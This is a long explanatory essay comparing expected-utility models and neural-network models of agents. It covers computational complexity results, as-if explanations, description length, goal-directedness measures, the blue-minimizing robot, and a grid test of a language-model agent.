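A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for solving it could be turned into one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of facts meets every condition on a list, such as "the gate is open or the owner is out". Checking a proposed combination is easy, but finding one that works may mean trying a large share of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations for *n* facts. Nobody has proved that a quick method is impossible,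 but *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that it is. The results below assume that this belief, or a related one, is correct.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that finding exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. A Bayesian network, unlike a neural network, is a diagram of which uncertain facts directly influence which others, with probabilities for those influences. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains that the proof works because such a diagram can encode satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met at once. For example, a network could contain twenty independent facts, each with a probability of one half, and another fact that holds only if the twenty meet every condition on the list. This last fact has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576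 if just one combination of the twenty meets every condition, and 0 if none does. Calculating its probability exactly would therefore show whether the conditions are compatible.

*A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that Cooper's result concerns the worst case, for networks of any kind with any set of facts as evidence. Some kinds of network need much less computation. If each of twenty facts depends only on the one before it, we can calculate each fact's probability from the previous one's with two multiplications, so 38 multiplications are enough to get from the first to the last.

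Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating a probability is also NP-hard, whether the approximation is absolute or relative. An absolute approximation must lie within a margin ε of the true probability *p*. A relative approximation must lie between *p*/(1 + ε) and *p*(1 + ε), so if *p* is 0.02 and ε is 1, any answer from 0.01 to 0.04 is acceptable. The textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* notes that even guaranteeing an absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so in the worst case no quick method can guarantee a smaller error than this does.

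Absolute approximation is hard only when there is evidence. Without evidence, one could simulate the situation 10,000 times using the network's probabilities and count how often a fact is true. The typical error would be at most half a percentage point. But if the dog has noticed something that happens in only one simulation in a million, nearly all of the simulations are useless. Relative approximation is hard even without evidence, because it requires distinguishing a probability of 0 from a tiny one, such as the 1 in 1,048,576 for the added fact.

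The main result on planning is in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. If the agent can always see the state it is in, dynamic programming finds the best policy in polynomial time. If it has only partial information about the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it even harder than satisfiability. The paper also gives reasons to think that no agent with limited memory could carry out the best policy quickly in every such problem, even after unlimited time to work it out beforehand.

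These results describe the worst case as problems grow without limit, so they don't imply that the dog's problem is hard. *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* adds that real problems often have structure that a method can exploit. The toy dog doesn't need a Bayesian network, because it updates *p* by moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards 0 or 1. It can also tolerate crude estimates. It barks when *p* is below 0.1, so an error of a factor of two would not change its choice when *p* is 0.02 or 0.5.

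### Which utilities are feasible to maximise

Camara studies an agent that knows the probabilities but has many decisions to make at once. A supermarket shopper, for example, chooses from hundreds of products, and the value of one may depend on which others are in the basket. With *k* options for each of *n* decisions, there are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. If utility is additively separable, meaning it is a sum with one term for each decision, the shopper can make each decision separately and evaluate only *n* × *k* options. For twenty decisions with two options each, that is 40 evaluations instead of 1,048,576.

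Suppose utility is symmetric, so that it doesn't matter which decision an amount comes from, as with income from different investments. Camara proved that maximising expected utility is then tractable if utility is additively separable, at least when the agent can make each decision freely, and NP-hard if it isn't. If an investor cares only about total income, utility is additively separable only if it is linear in income. So if the investor is averse to risk, as economists usually assume, no feasible method can find the best portfolio in every case.

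One of Camara's examples shows where the difficulty comes from. A person can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil. She chooses whether her apple will be delivered if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and does the same for her orange. Choosing different sides guarantees her a fruit to eat, worth 1, while choosing the same side gives her one only half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. Neither side is better for either fruit on its own, so she has to consider the two choices together. With many fruits, and a draw with many possible results instead of a coin toss, finding the best combination becomes as hard as choosing a set of true-or-false values that meets the most conditions on a list.

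Without symmetry, maximisation can still be tractable when utility includes some links between decisions. Suppose somebody chooses which of three cities to live in and whether to buy each of 19 products, such as snow boots and swimsuits. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products. There are 3 × 2<sup>19</sup> combinations, about 1.6 million, but the person can work out the best purchases for each city separately, which takes 3 × 19 × 2 = 114 evaluations, and then pick the city. Under a stronger assumption than the one about satisfiability, Camara showed that maximisation is tractable only if the links remain sparse in this way as the number of decisions grows.

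The dog at the gate has one decision with two options. Camara points out that an agent with only two or three options can evaluate each in turn, whatever the shape of its utility function, as long as the utility of any single outcome is easy to calculate. Tractability also doesn't limit what an agent does in any one situation, because the agent could have memorised the answer, as a dog may have after meeting a thousand strangers at the same gate.

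In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara answers the objection that worst cases are rare. An agent might have a method that takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. It could stop the method after a minute and, if there was no answer yet, choose something inferior. This agent would always be quick, but it wouldn't strictly maximise expected utility, which allows no exceptions. This is a sound defence of the theorems, but a model that was right 99% of the time would still be very useful to somebody who wants to predict a dog's behaviour.

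### Behaving as if

Even if the dog's problem were intractable, the argument would still need its fourth step. For timtyler, an expected-utility model was an as-if model, so it didn't matter whether the dog calculated anything. This is a standard position. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild quotes the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that the theory should be judged by whether it predicts choices accurately enough, not by whether people make the calculations. Lopez-Wild also quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who wrote, "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure."

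The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford used the same defence for models of the mind. They argued that birds can fly without knowing any aerodynamics, however difficult the calculations are. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) object in detail in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. An as-if model still claims that the agent gives the best response to every input. If no procedure can do that in a reasonable time, the agent can't either, whatever is going on inside it.

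Van Rooij and colleagues consider several ways an agent might avoid the difficulty of calculating expected utility exactly. The agent may reach the answer by a physical process instead of computing it, but claims that soap films solve an NP-hard problem about shortest connections have failed under scrutiny. The calculation may instead be unconscious and spread across a network of neurons. That doesn't help either, because NP-hardness applies to recurrent neural networks as much as to any other kind of computer.

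This point weakens both SilasBarta's argument and timtyler's reply. If the best response is intractable, a neural network that always gave it would be as impossible as a dog that calculated it. The speed of the bark is therefore a reason to doubt that any quick agent behaves optimally in every situation, but not a reason to prefer one notation over another for the same behaviour. A network model has the advantage only if it captures the departures from optimal behaviour.

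Evolution or earlier learning might have stored the answers in advance. For twenty features, this would take a table of 1,048,576 entries, which a dog's brain might conceivably hold, but for sixty it would take over a billion billion. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that stored answers would avoid the problem, but they think this is implausible for most mental abilities, since people and animals cope with situations that neither they nor their ancestors have met.

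Defenders of as-if models can also say that the agent uses a rule of thumb that gives the best response most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the rule and the optimal model then make contradictory predictions wherever the rule doesn't give the best response. If the agent follows the rule, the rule correctly describes its behaviour and the optimal model is false. Calling the behaviour an approximation helps only if someone can show that a good approximation is feasible, and results such as Dagum and Luby's mean that it often isn't.

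This reply is stronger against using a model to explain behaviour than against using it to predict behaviour. Engineers use Newton's laws knowing that they fail at very high speeds, and a modeller can use an optimal model of a dog knowing that it fails in some complicated situations. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that an intractable model can be a useful working hypothesis, but they reject using the words "as if" to dismiss its intractability permanently.

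Their own solution is to limit the situations that the model covers. Birds fly well in ordinary winds and fail in violent storms, so a theory of flight should say which winds it applies to. An intractable model often becomes tractable if some quantity, such as the number of interacting features, stays small. Within those limits, the agent can behave as the model prescribes. The toy model of the dog is already limited to one kind of threat, two actions and no planning.

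### Cheap utilities and informative ones

In a later discussion, timtyler gave a different answer to the objection that expected utility is intractable to calculate. A modeller can turn any model of an agent into a utility model by wrapping it, so utility models can't be harder to calculate than other models. This is correct, because a wrapper takes hardly any longer to run than the model inside it.

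Suppose the dog in the twenty-feature example can see all twenty features before it acts. Its policy then has 1,048,576 entries, one for each combination. If a modeller has the whole table, the wrapper needs only one look-up for each decision, but it can't supply a missing entry. A utility function that adds up twenty terms for each action takes slightly more computation than the look-up, but after a few dozen or a few hundred observations it predicts the dog's choice for every combination, including new ones.

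A utility function can be both easy to calculate and informative if its features contribute separately. When they interact in complicated ways, the modeller has to give up one or the other. The short utility function for chess describes a player's aims, but finding the move it recommends can take an enormous amount of calculation. A wrapper avoids this calculation because another model, or the player, has already chosen the move. timtyler gives utilities two advantages, that they reveal what an agent is after and that they are no harder to calculate than anything else. In a case like this, the short function has the first advantage and the wrapper has the second.

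### Counting the cost of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths took another approach in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), which assumes that an agent makes the best use of limited time and brainpower. The modeller lists the procedures that the agent's brain could run. For each one, the modeller calculates the average utility of the resulting actions and subtracts a penalty for the time and brainpower it uses. The modeller then predicts that the agent will use the procedure with the highest net utility.

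Suppose the right action at the gate is worth 1 to the dog and the wrong one 0. The dog can recall past encounters one at a time, and each recollection independently points to the right action 70% of the time. If the dog follows the majority of three recollections, it will be right 78.4% of the time. But if each recollection takes time that reduces the payoff by 0.05, the expected payoff is 0.784 − 0.15 = 0.634 with three recollections and 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 with one. The dog therefore does best to recall a single encounter and act on it, even though it will be wrong 30% of the time.

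An ordinary expected-utility model can match this error rate with the formula for random choice that researchers use for gambles. If η is about 0.85, the dog takes the better action 70% of the time when it is better by 1. If that action becomes better by 5, the resource-rational dog should recall eleven encounters and choose correctly 92% of the time, whereas the formula with the same η predicts 98.6%. An experimenter could therefore test whether errors come from a limit on thinking by changing the stakes. Changing the time pressure could test this too, because it would change how much utility the dog loses with each recollection.

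This approach satisfies van Rooij and colleagues' demand for tractability, because the brain can run every procedure on the list. Finding the best procedure could be harder than the original problem, but the dog doesn't have to find it. Evolution and learning may have already found it, or found one that is merely good. However, the modeller chooses the costs and the list of procedures. Someone who sets a new cost for each experiment can explain almost any mistake as a sensible way to save effort, and the model becomes another wrapper. The illustration avoids this by using the same cost of 0.05 at both stakes.

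### The modeller's own costs

SilasBarta's second step concerns the time the dog would need, but a modeller doesn't have to work within the dog's time limit. An ordinary computer can multiply and add a million pairs of numbers in a few thousandths of a second, and a scientist can spend a week predicting a bark that took half a second. Something that is easy for an agent may also be laborious to model. The worms in Katzen and colleagues' experiment chose between foods by swinging their heads, but the economists needed a computer to fit a utility function to the results.

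Before calculating anything, the modeller has to find the agent's utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a suitable one exists if the agent's preferences satisfy their axioms. In principle, the modeller can find it by assigning the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then offering the agent a choice between some other outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. If the agent prefers the sure outcome, the modeller raises the chance of the best outcome to 75%, and if it prefers the gamble, the modeller lowers the chance to 25%. Each choice halves the range in which that outcome's utility can lie, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth.

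Lopez-Wild points out that the usual proof of the theorem shows that a point of indifference exists without showing how to calculate it. This matters when there are infinitely many outcomes, as there are with amounts of money. Lopez-Wild proves that a procedure with access to the agent's preferences can calculate a utility function for these cases too. The proof assumes that the preferences are continuous and that a program can list everything the agent ranks above or below any simple gamble. It doesn't establish whether the calculation can be fast.

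For the dog with twenty features, the main obstacle to measuring utilities is the time it takes. If every combination of features has its own utility, finding them all at ten choices each would take over ten million choices. If the utility function is a sum over features, about 200 choices are enough. Separable utilities therefore reduce the modeller's work as much as the dog's. Even 200 is probably too low for an animal that has to learn each probability by experience.

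### The errors that shortcuts leave

SilasBarta thought that the shortcuts in a quick brain would skew its choices in ways that an exact model misses. Camara's work offers a way to examine this, because one of the shortcuts it covers, taking linked decisions one at a time, is common in people. Psychologists call it narrow bracketing. In an experiment that Camara cites, Tversky and Kahneman (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981) asked people to make two choices together:

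- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in both cases. No utility function that depends only on total money and increases with it can produce the majority's choice.

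An expected-utility model can still produce the popular choices if its utility function treats the two amounts separately. In one such model, the utility of a gain is its square root, the utility of a loss is minus the square root of its size, and the two are added. The sure gain is then worth 15.5 and the risky one 0.25 × 31.6 = 7.9, while the sure loss is worth −27.4 and the risky one 0.75 × −31.6 = −23.7. The model therefore picks the sure gain and the risky loss, which are the popular options. Camara proved more generally that an agent that maximises expected utility and brackets narrowly makes the same choices as one with an additively separable utility function. In this example, narrow bracketing leads to an error when the choices are judged by total wealth, but a utility model can capture that error exactly.

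Other shortcuts leave errors that such a model can't capture. Camara proved that, for many goals that are not separable, no feasible way of choosing can both guarantee some fixed fraction of the best possible payoff and maximise the expected value of a continuous utility function of the outcomes. Yet some feasible methods guarantee at least half of the best payoff. An agent that uses one of them does well by its own standard, but its choices fit no expected-utility model except one that lets utilities depend on the set of options, as a wrapper does. To predict such an agent, the modeller would have to describe its method.

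The theorem relies on many linked decisions, so it supports SilasBarta's view more strongly for an agent that faces many such decisions than for a dog deciding whether to bark. It also doesn't explain why some worms preferred smell A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that researchers traced to particular neurons. The worms chose between two smells at a time, which required almost no calculation, so more time would not have helped them.

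## When the more abstract description is better

A good abstract description leaves out only the details that don't matter to the question being asked. A train timetable omits the state of the engine, which doesn't matter to a passenger who wants to know when to be on the platform. But a mechanic trying to find out why the train broke down needs that information. So when timtyler said that "likes food and sex and dislikes being hit" is more useful than a wiring diagram of the dog, the claim was incomplete without a stated purpose.

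### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds numbers (computational) by working digit by digit and carrying the tens (algorithmic), using cogs or a chip (implementation).

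Expected-utility models usually belong to the computational level. Networks belong mostly to the algorithmic level and sometimes to the implementation level, according to *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about Bayesian models, which describe how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs. These models correspond to the belief half of an expected-utility model. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) treats Bayesian models and networks as complementary. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes the two approaches as historically in tension because researchers must often choose one.

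An expected-utility model and a neural-network model of the same agent can both be right, just as a cash register can both add and have cogs. But if the register prints 5 for 2 + 2, "it adds" is wrong, whatever is inside. Similarly, a fixed ranking of smells and a model of the worm's neurons can both be true as long as they predict the same choices. They predicted different choices when a third smell reversed the worms' preference.

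A model's notation also doesn't determine its level of abstraction. The one-weight network summarised the dog's behaviour and wasn't meant to describe real neurons, so it was as abstract as the expected-utility model beside it. Someone who claims that the dog's brain multiplies probabilities by utilities is using the expected-utility model at the algorithmic level, where evidence about the brain could refute it.

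The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the same issue through prediction. Someone who takes what he called the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its material and the laws of physics, while someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item, even if that description has to list exceptions. Suppose a picture has 1,000 black or white dots in regular stripes, except that ten dots have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 1,000 bits. Describing the stripes takes a few bits and each exception takes about ten, so the whole picture takes little more than 100. Dennett thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind. He accepted that two observers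 might find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact that makes one of them correct.

### The thermostat

Timtyler thought the utility framework covered even thermostats. A common design uses a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and timtyler expected its utility function to be fairly simple because the bend is proportional to the temperature. Richard_Kennaway asked exactly what that function was, since the only one he could see was a wrapper. Timtyler replied that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology and is still useful. But timtyler left the discussion without writing a function down, and Kennaway compared the missing functions to invisible dragons.

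It isn't hard to supply one. Suppose the setting is 20 degrees, and the thermostat's "belief" is that the room will warm by 1 degree in the next ten minutes with the heating on and cool by 1 degree with it off. If *T* is the temperature after those ten minutes, let

U(*T*) = −(*T* − 20)²

At 18 degrees, turning the heating on leads to 19 degrees and a utility of −1, while leaving it off leads to 17 degrees and a utility of −9, so the model turns it on. At 21 degrees, the utilities are −4 and 0, so the heating stays off. At 20 degrees, the two options tie.

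This function meets Kennaway's demand because it assigns utilities to temperatures, not to the thermostat's actions. It would also apply to a machine that could open a window or start a fan. But for a thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off, the rule "heat below 20" is shorter, makes the same predictions, and doesn't require a belief about how fast the room warms.

SilasBarta argued that we learn more from knowing the goal of an agent that can do many things than from knowing the goal of a thermostat. Suppose a dog crosses a field in twenty steps, each to the north, south, east or west. It could take about 1.1 trillion different walks. If we know that it is taking a shortest route to a bowl ten steps north and ten steps east, only 184,756 remain. For a single decision by a thermostat, knowing the goal can rule out at most one of two options.

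A goal is most informative when the agent needs different actions in different situations to reach it and no short rule lists them. The number of actions isn't quite the right measure of this. A robot that can only turn or roll forward has two actions, but its goal is worth knowing because it can reach its charging point by a huge number of sequences. A thermostat makes thousands of decisions a year, but one short rule covers them all.

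Which description is better also depends on what someone wants to predict. The rule "heat below 20" is enough to predict what the switch will do. To predict how warm the bedroom will be at midnight, it is easier to use "keeps the room near 20", because using the rule would also require knowing how quickly the house loses heat.

### Counting bits

Another commenter objected that utility functions are too long, and compared them to the nested crystal spheres that ancient astronomers used to explain the motions of the planets. Aristotle needed 55 spheres, whereas Newton's laws cover the same motions with a few formulas, plus a mass, a position and a velocity for each body. In the commenter's view, a utility function can be made to fit a human, but it takes more bits than a description of the person's interests and tolerances. Because utility functions can fit any behaviour, they don't make any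 particular behaviour more likely, and so they compress badly. The reply was that a computer can model a bridge although nothing inside the computer resembles one. This defends a model whose internal workings don't resemble what it models, but it doesn't address the objection about length.

*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) summarises a statistical method for comparing models by description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data with the model's help. The best model has the smallest total. If the model gave an event probability *q*, stating that event takes −log₂ *q* bits, so an event with probability one half takes 1 bit and one with probability one eighth takes 3.

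The notebook records forty encounters at the gate, and a plain list of the barks and silences takes 40 bits. Suppose a model predicts barking within five metres and silence beyond, with 90% confidence, and is wrong four times. Recording an outcome then takes about 0.15 bits when the prediction is correct and about 3.3 when it is wrong, for a total of 19 bits. Stating the distance and the level of confidence might take another 10 bits, which still makes the model's description shorter than the list.

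The commenter is right that wrappers are always slightly longer than the policies they copy, but nobody in the exchange counted bits for an ordinary utility function. Tolerances are easy to express as utilities. For example, a person who doesn't mind any temperature from 19 to 21 degrees has a utility of 0 in that range and a negative utility outside it. When data on gambles were scarce, utility curves with two free parameters predicted people's choices well, which suggests that short utility functions can describe some human behaviour.

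### Food on a grid

Suppose an animal lives on a ten-by-ten grid with food in one cell, and from any other cell it takes a shortest path to the food. We could describe its behavior with a table that lists its move from each of the other 99 cells. There are four possible moves, so each entry takes 2 bits and the table takes 198. If the food moves, we need a new table.

The alternative is to state a goal and a planner, a program that finds shortest paths and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Suppose the planner takes 1,000 bits. Each food location then adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The last column of the table shows a third description, the rule "step towards the food", which we assume takes 100 bits plus the location.

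| Food locations | Tables of moves | Goal and planner | "Step towards the food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 1,007 | 107 |
| 5 | 990 | 1,033 | 133 |
| 6 | 1,188 | 1,040 | 140 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 1,664 | 764 |

From the sixth location on, the goal is a shorter description than the tables. But on an open grid the simple rule is shorter than both, and it involves no planning. The tables were an unfair comparison because they describe a reaction at unnecessary length. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that a policy that gives the same action across whole regions can be encoded by the regions' boundaries. Here the animal steps right everywhere to the left of the food and left everywhere to the right of it, so the description needs little more than the food's location.

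Walls change the result, because an animal that only steps towards the food will push against a wall forever, while one that plans will go round it. To keep the simple rule, we would have to list the cells where the real animal does something else. Each exception takes about 6.6 bits to identify the cell and 1.6 to specify which of the three other moves the animal makes. If there are ten exceptions for each food location, they add about 82 bits per location. The planner needs a map of the walls, which takes one bit per cell, or 100 bits, and is only needed once. On these figures, the planner becomes the shorter description at the thirteenth food location.

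A network's description can be as short as either. For the simple rule, the network needs two inputs (the horizontal and vertical distances to the food) and four output units (one for each direction). Each of the eight weights is 1, −1 or 0, so stating them all takes about 13 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the layout.

A simple network can guide an animal to food through a grid with walls, using one unit for each cell. The unit at the food is held at 1 and the units in the walls at 0. Every other unit repeatedly adds up its four neighbours' activity and multiplies the total by 0.2. The animal steps to whichever neighbouring cell is most active. Each of these units can be at most four-fifths as active as its most active neighbour, so if a route to the food exists, the animal always has a more active cell to step to and eventually reaches the food, though not always by the shortest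 route. The network has a hundred units, but describing it takes only one weight. The Sokoban network learned something similar, using the same weights to extend paths all over the board.

So stating the goal and the layout once and working out the moves from them makes the description shorter, and this can be done in either notation. SilasBarta was right that a network need not be the longer model, and timtyler was also right that a description of what an animal seeks can be far shorter than a list of what it does.

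### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation. Describing a system as a device means stating how it maps inputs to outputs, and describing it as an agent means stating what it optimises. They called the thermostat a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. A clear example of an agent was the part of the go program AlphaGo that plays well without looking ahead. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

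Orseau and colleagues tested a system that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They considered two descriptions of the system, as a device or as an agent. A device followed a table that gave a move for each combination of its last move and what was in front of it. The table had 24 entries, so there were about 280 trillion possible tables. An agent took the quickest route to one of the balloons, with some error rate. Orseau and colleagues calculated how probable the observed moves were under each description, averaging over all the tables for the device and over all the balloons and error rates for the agent. They then used Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, to get the probability that the system was an agent.

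The next table converts their results to bits. A difference of one bit doubles the odds in favour of the shorter description.

| What the system did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Followed the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached a balloon by a slow route | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 |
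| Moved at random | 204 | 208 |

The results mostly match what an observer would say. Even the system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

The result for the random walk is harder to interpret. The calculation gives a 92% probability that the walk came from a device. But a plain list of its 100 moves takes only 200 bits, fewer than either description, so the 92% means only that the device description was the better of two poor ones.

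The result also depends on which goals the experimenters allow. The system that changed balloons counts as an agent only because they let agents change goals. With a fixed goal, the agent description takes 133 bits, more than the device description. The wall-follower might have looked more like an agent if "stay near the wall" had been on the list of goals.

The comparison also left out the bits needed to describe the agent description's planner and its map of the grid. When the system went straight to a balloon, the agent description was 10 bits shorter, and including a 1,000-bit planner would have made it much longer instead. RobinZ raised this objection to timtyler, but the planner needs to be counted only once. A person who has spent a lifetime predicting people and dogs already has something like a planner and can reuse it for the next animal without adding those bits again.

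### Later measures

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a utility function predicts a system than chance does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. Predicting by chance gives a log loss of 1 bit per choice. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, a model in which it wants cheese but sometimes errs has an average loss of 0.72 bits, an improvement of 0.28 bits. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the improvement is the full bit. The maximum improvement grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each, which quantifies SilasBarta's point about thermostats.

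An agent scores lower when its goal is easier. In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target on a small grid from one square to four. As the target grew, the score of an agent that acted perfectly fell, because more ways of moving would have reached the target by luck. They also had to exclude utilities that depend on the agent's own actions, because allowing them gives every policy without randomness the highest possible score. The measure is informative only when the utilities concern something else, such as where the agent ends up. Because more predictable agents score higher, a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

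Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. These are different goals, and all of them fit a mouse that has run down one corridor. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) adds that whether something counts as an agent depends on earlier choices, including where to draw its boundary. For example, a thermostat on its own looks like a switch, but together with the heater it looks more like something that controls a room's temperature.

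Modellers like timtyler can accept all this, because they only want the model to fit the animal's behaviour. The serious risk is that a goal fits everything the animal has done so far but fails to predict what it does in a new situation.

### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described such a case in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). A robot rolls forward, sweeps a camera across the scene, and fires a laser at any part of the picture that is blue enough. Anyone who watched it would conclude that it wants to eliminate blue objects. Then somebody puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. On every visit, the robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and never at the projector.

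Next, somebody puts a colour-swapping lens over the camera, so that yellow objects look blue. The robot doesn't try to stop this, and afterwards it shoots yellow objects. Alexander then imagines adding a module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms and lenses. The robot's behaviour stays the same, because the module has no control over the laser.

One could patch the goal to "remove whatever looks blue through the present camera, except for holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, since every new situation would need another patch. In his terms, the robot executes a behaviour rather than maximising a utility. The description "shoot what looks blue" is at least as short as "wants less blue in the world", and it needs no exceptions.

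In the comments, Wei Dai constructed an expected-utility model that fits the robot's behaviour. In this model, the robot treats the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, assigns negative utility to blue ones, and always expects a shot to turn a blue cell another colour. It fires at the hologram for ever because failures never change that belief. The evidence therefore rules out only the combination that observers had assumed, a dislike of blue objects and beliefs that respond to evidence, not every utility function. Wei Dai's version makes the same predictions as the original program but takes longer to state.

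### Tests that would have exposed it

The observers were wrong because they had watched the robot only in situations where shooting at blue and removing blue objects had the same result. To tell the goal from the program, they needed situations in which the two lead to different actions. The first two situations below are Alexander's. The third is based on a commenter's suggestion that when circumstances change, an agent with a goal changes its means but keeps the same end.

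| Situation | Robot that wants fewer blue objects | Alexander's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hologram that shots can't remove | Stops firing at it, or destroys the projector | Fires on every visit |
| Lens that makes yellow look blue | Removes the lens, or corrects for it | Shoots yellow objects |
| Blue object in a grey box, with a button that destroys it | Presses the button | Rolls past |

The middle column assumes that the robot can learn what holograms, lenses and buttons do, and that it has an arm. Without that ability or an arm, a robot that hated blue might fail all three tests because it didn't understand the devices or couldn't operate them. An experimenter would therefore have to check first that the robot could press a button for some other purpose.

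A commenter interested in control theory thought that the robot did have a goal, to keep the number of blue objects at zero, and merely failed outside the conditions it was built for. A thermostat also fails if someone puts a candle beside it, since the heating stays off while the rest of the room gets cold, but people still say that thermostats control temperature. Alexander answered that a real goal stays the same in every context, so a robot that really wanted to kill terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to make it build cars.

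This is partly a dispute over the word "goal", but the candle also shows how a test can improve a description. Putting a candle next to the thermostat makes "keeps the room at 20" false, while "keeps the sensor at 20" remains true at least as long as the heating can affect the sensor's temperature. A modeller who knows this can still use "keeps the room at 20" for houses where there are no candles near the thermostat.

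Without such tests, more observation of the same kind may not help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how precisely an agent's past behaviour can predict its behaviour in a new environment, even assuming that the agent is guided by a model of the world.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on a language model, a network trained on text, that had to find its way to a goal square on grids of various sizes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, didn't detectably change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. These results fit the description "it wants to reach the goal square".

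Then they left the key on the grid and removed the door. The agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were steps towards the key. Perhaps it had acquired an attraction to keys, or perhaps it expected that a key might be useful, since its instructions had explained what keys were for. As with the dog, we can't tell from the counts whether the cause was a utility or a belief. But they do show that "wants to reach the goal square" is an incomplete description of the agent, which an observer who had only rotated the grids would not have discovered.
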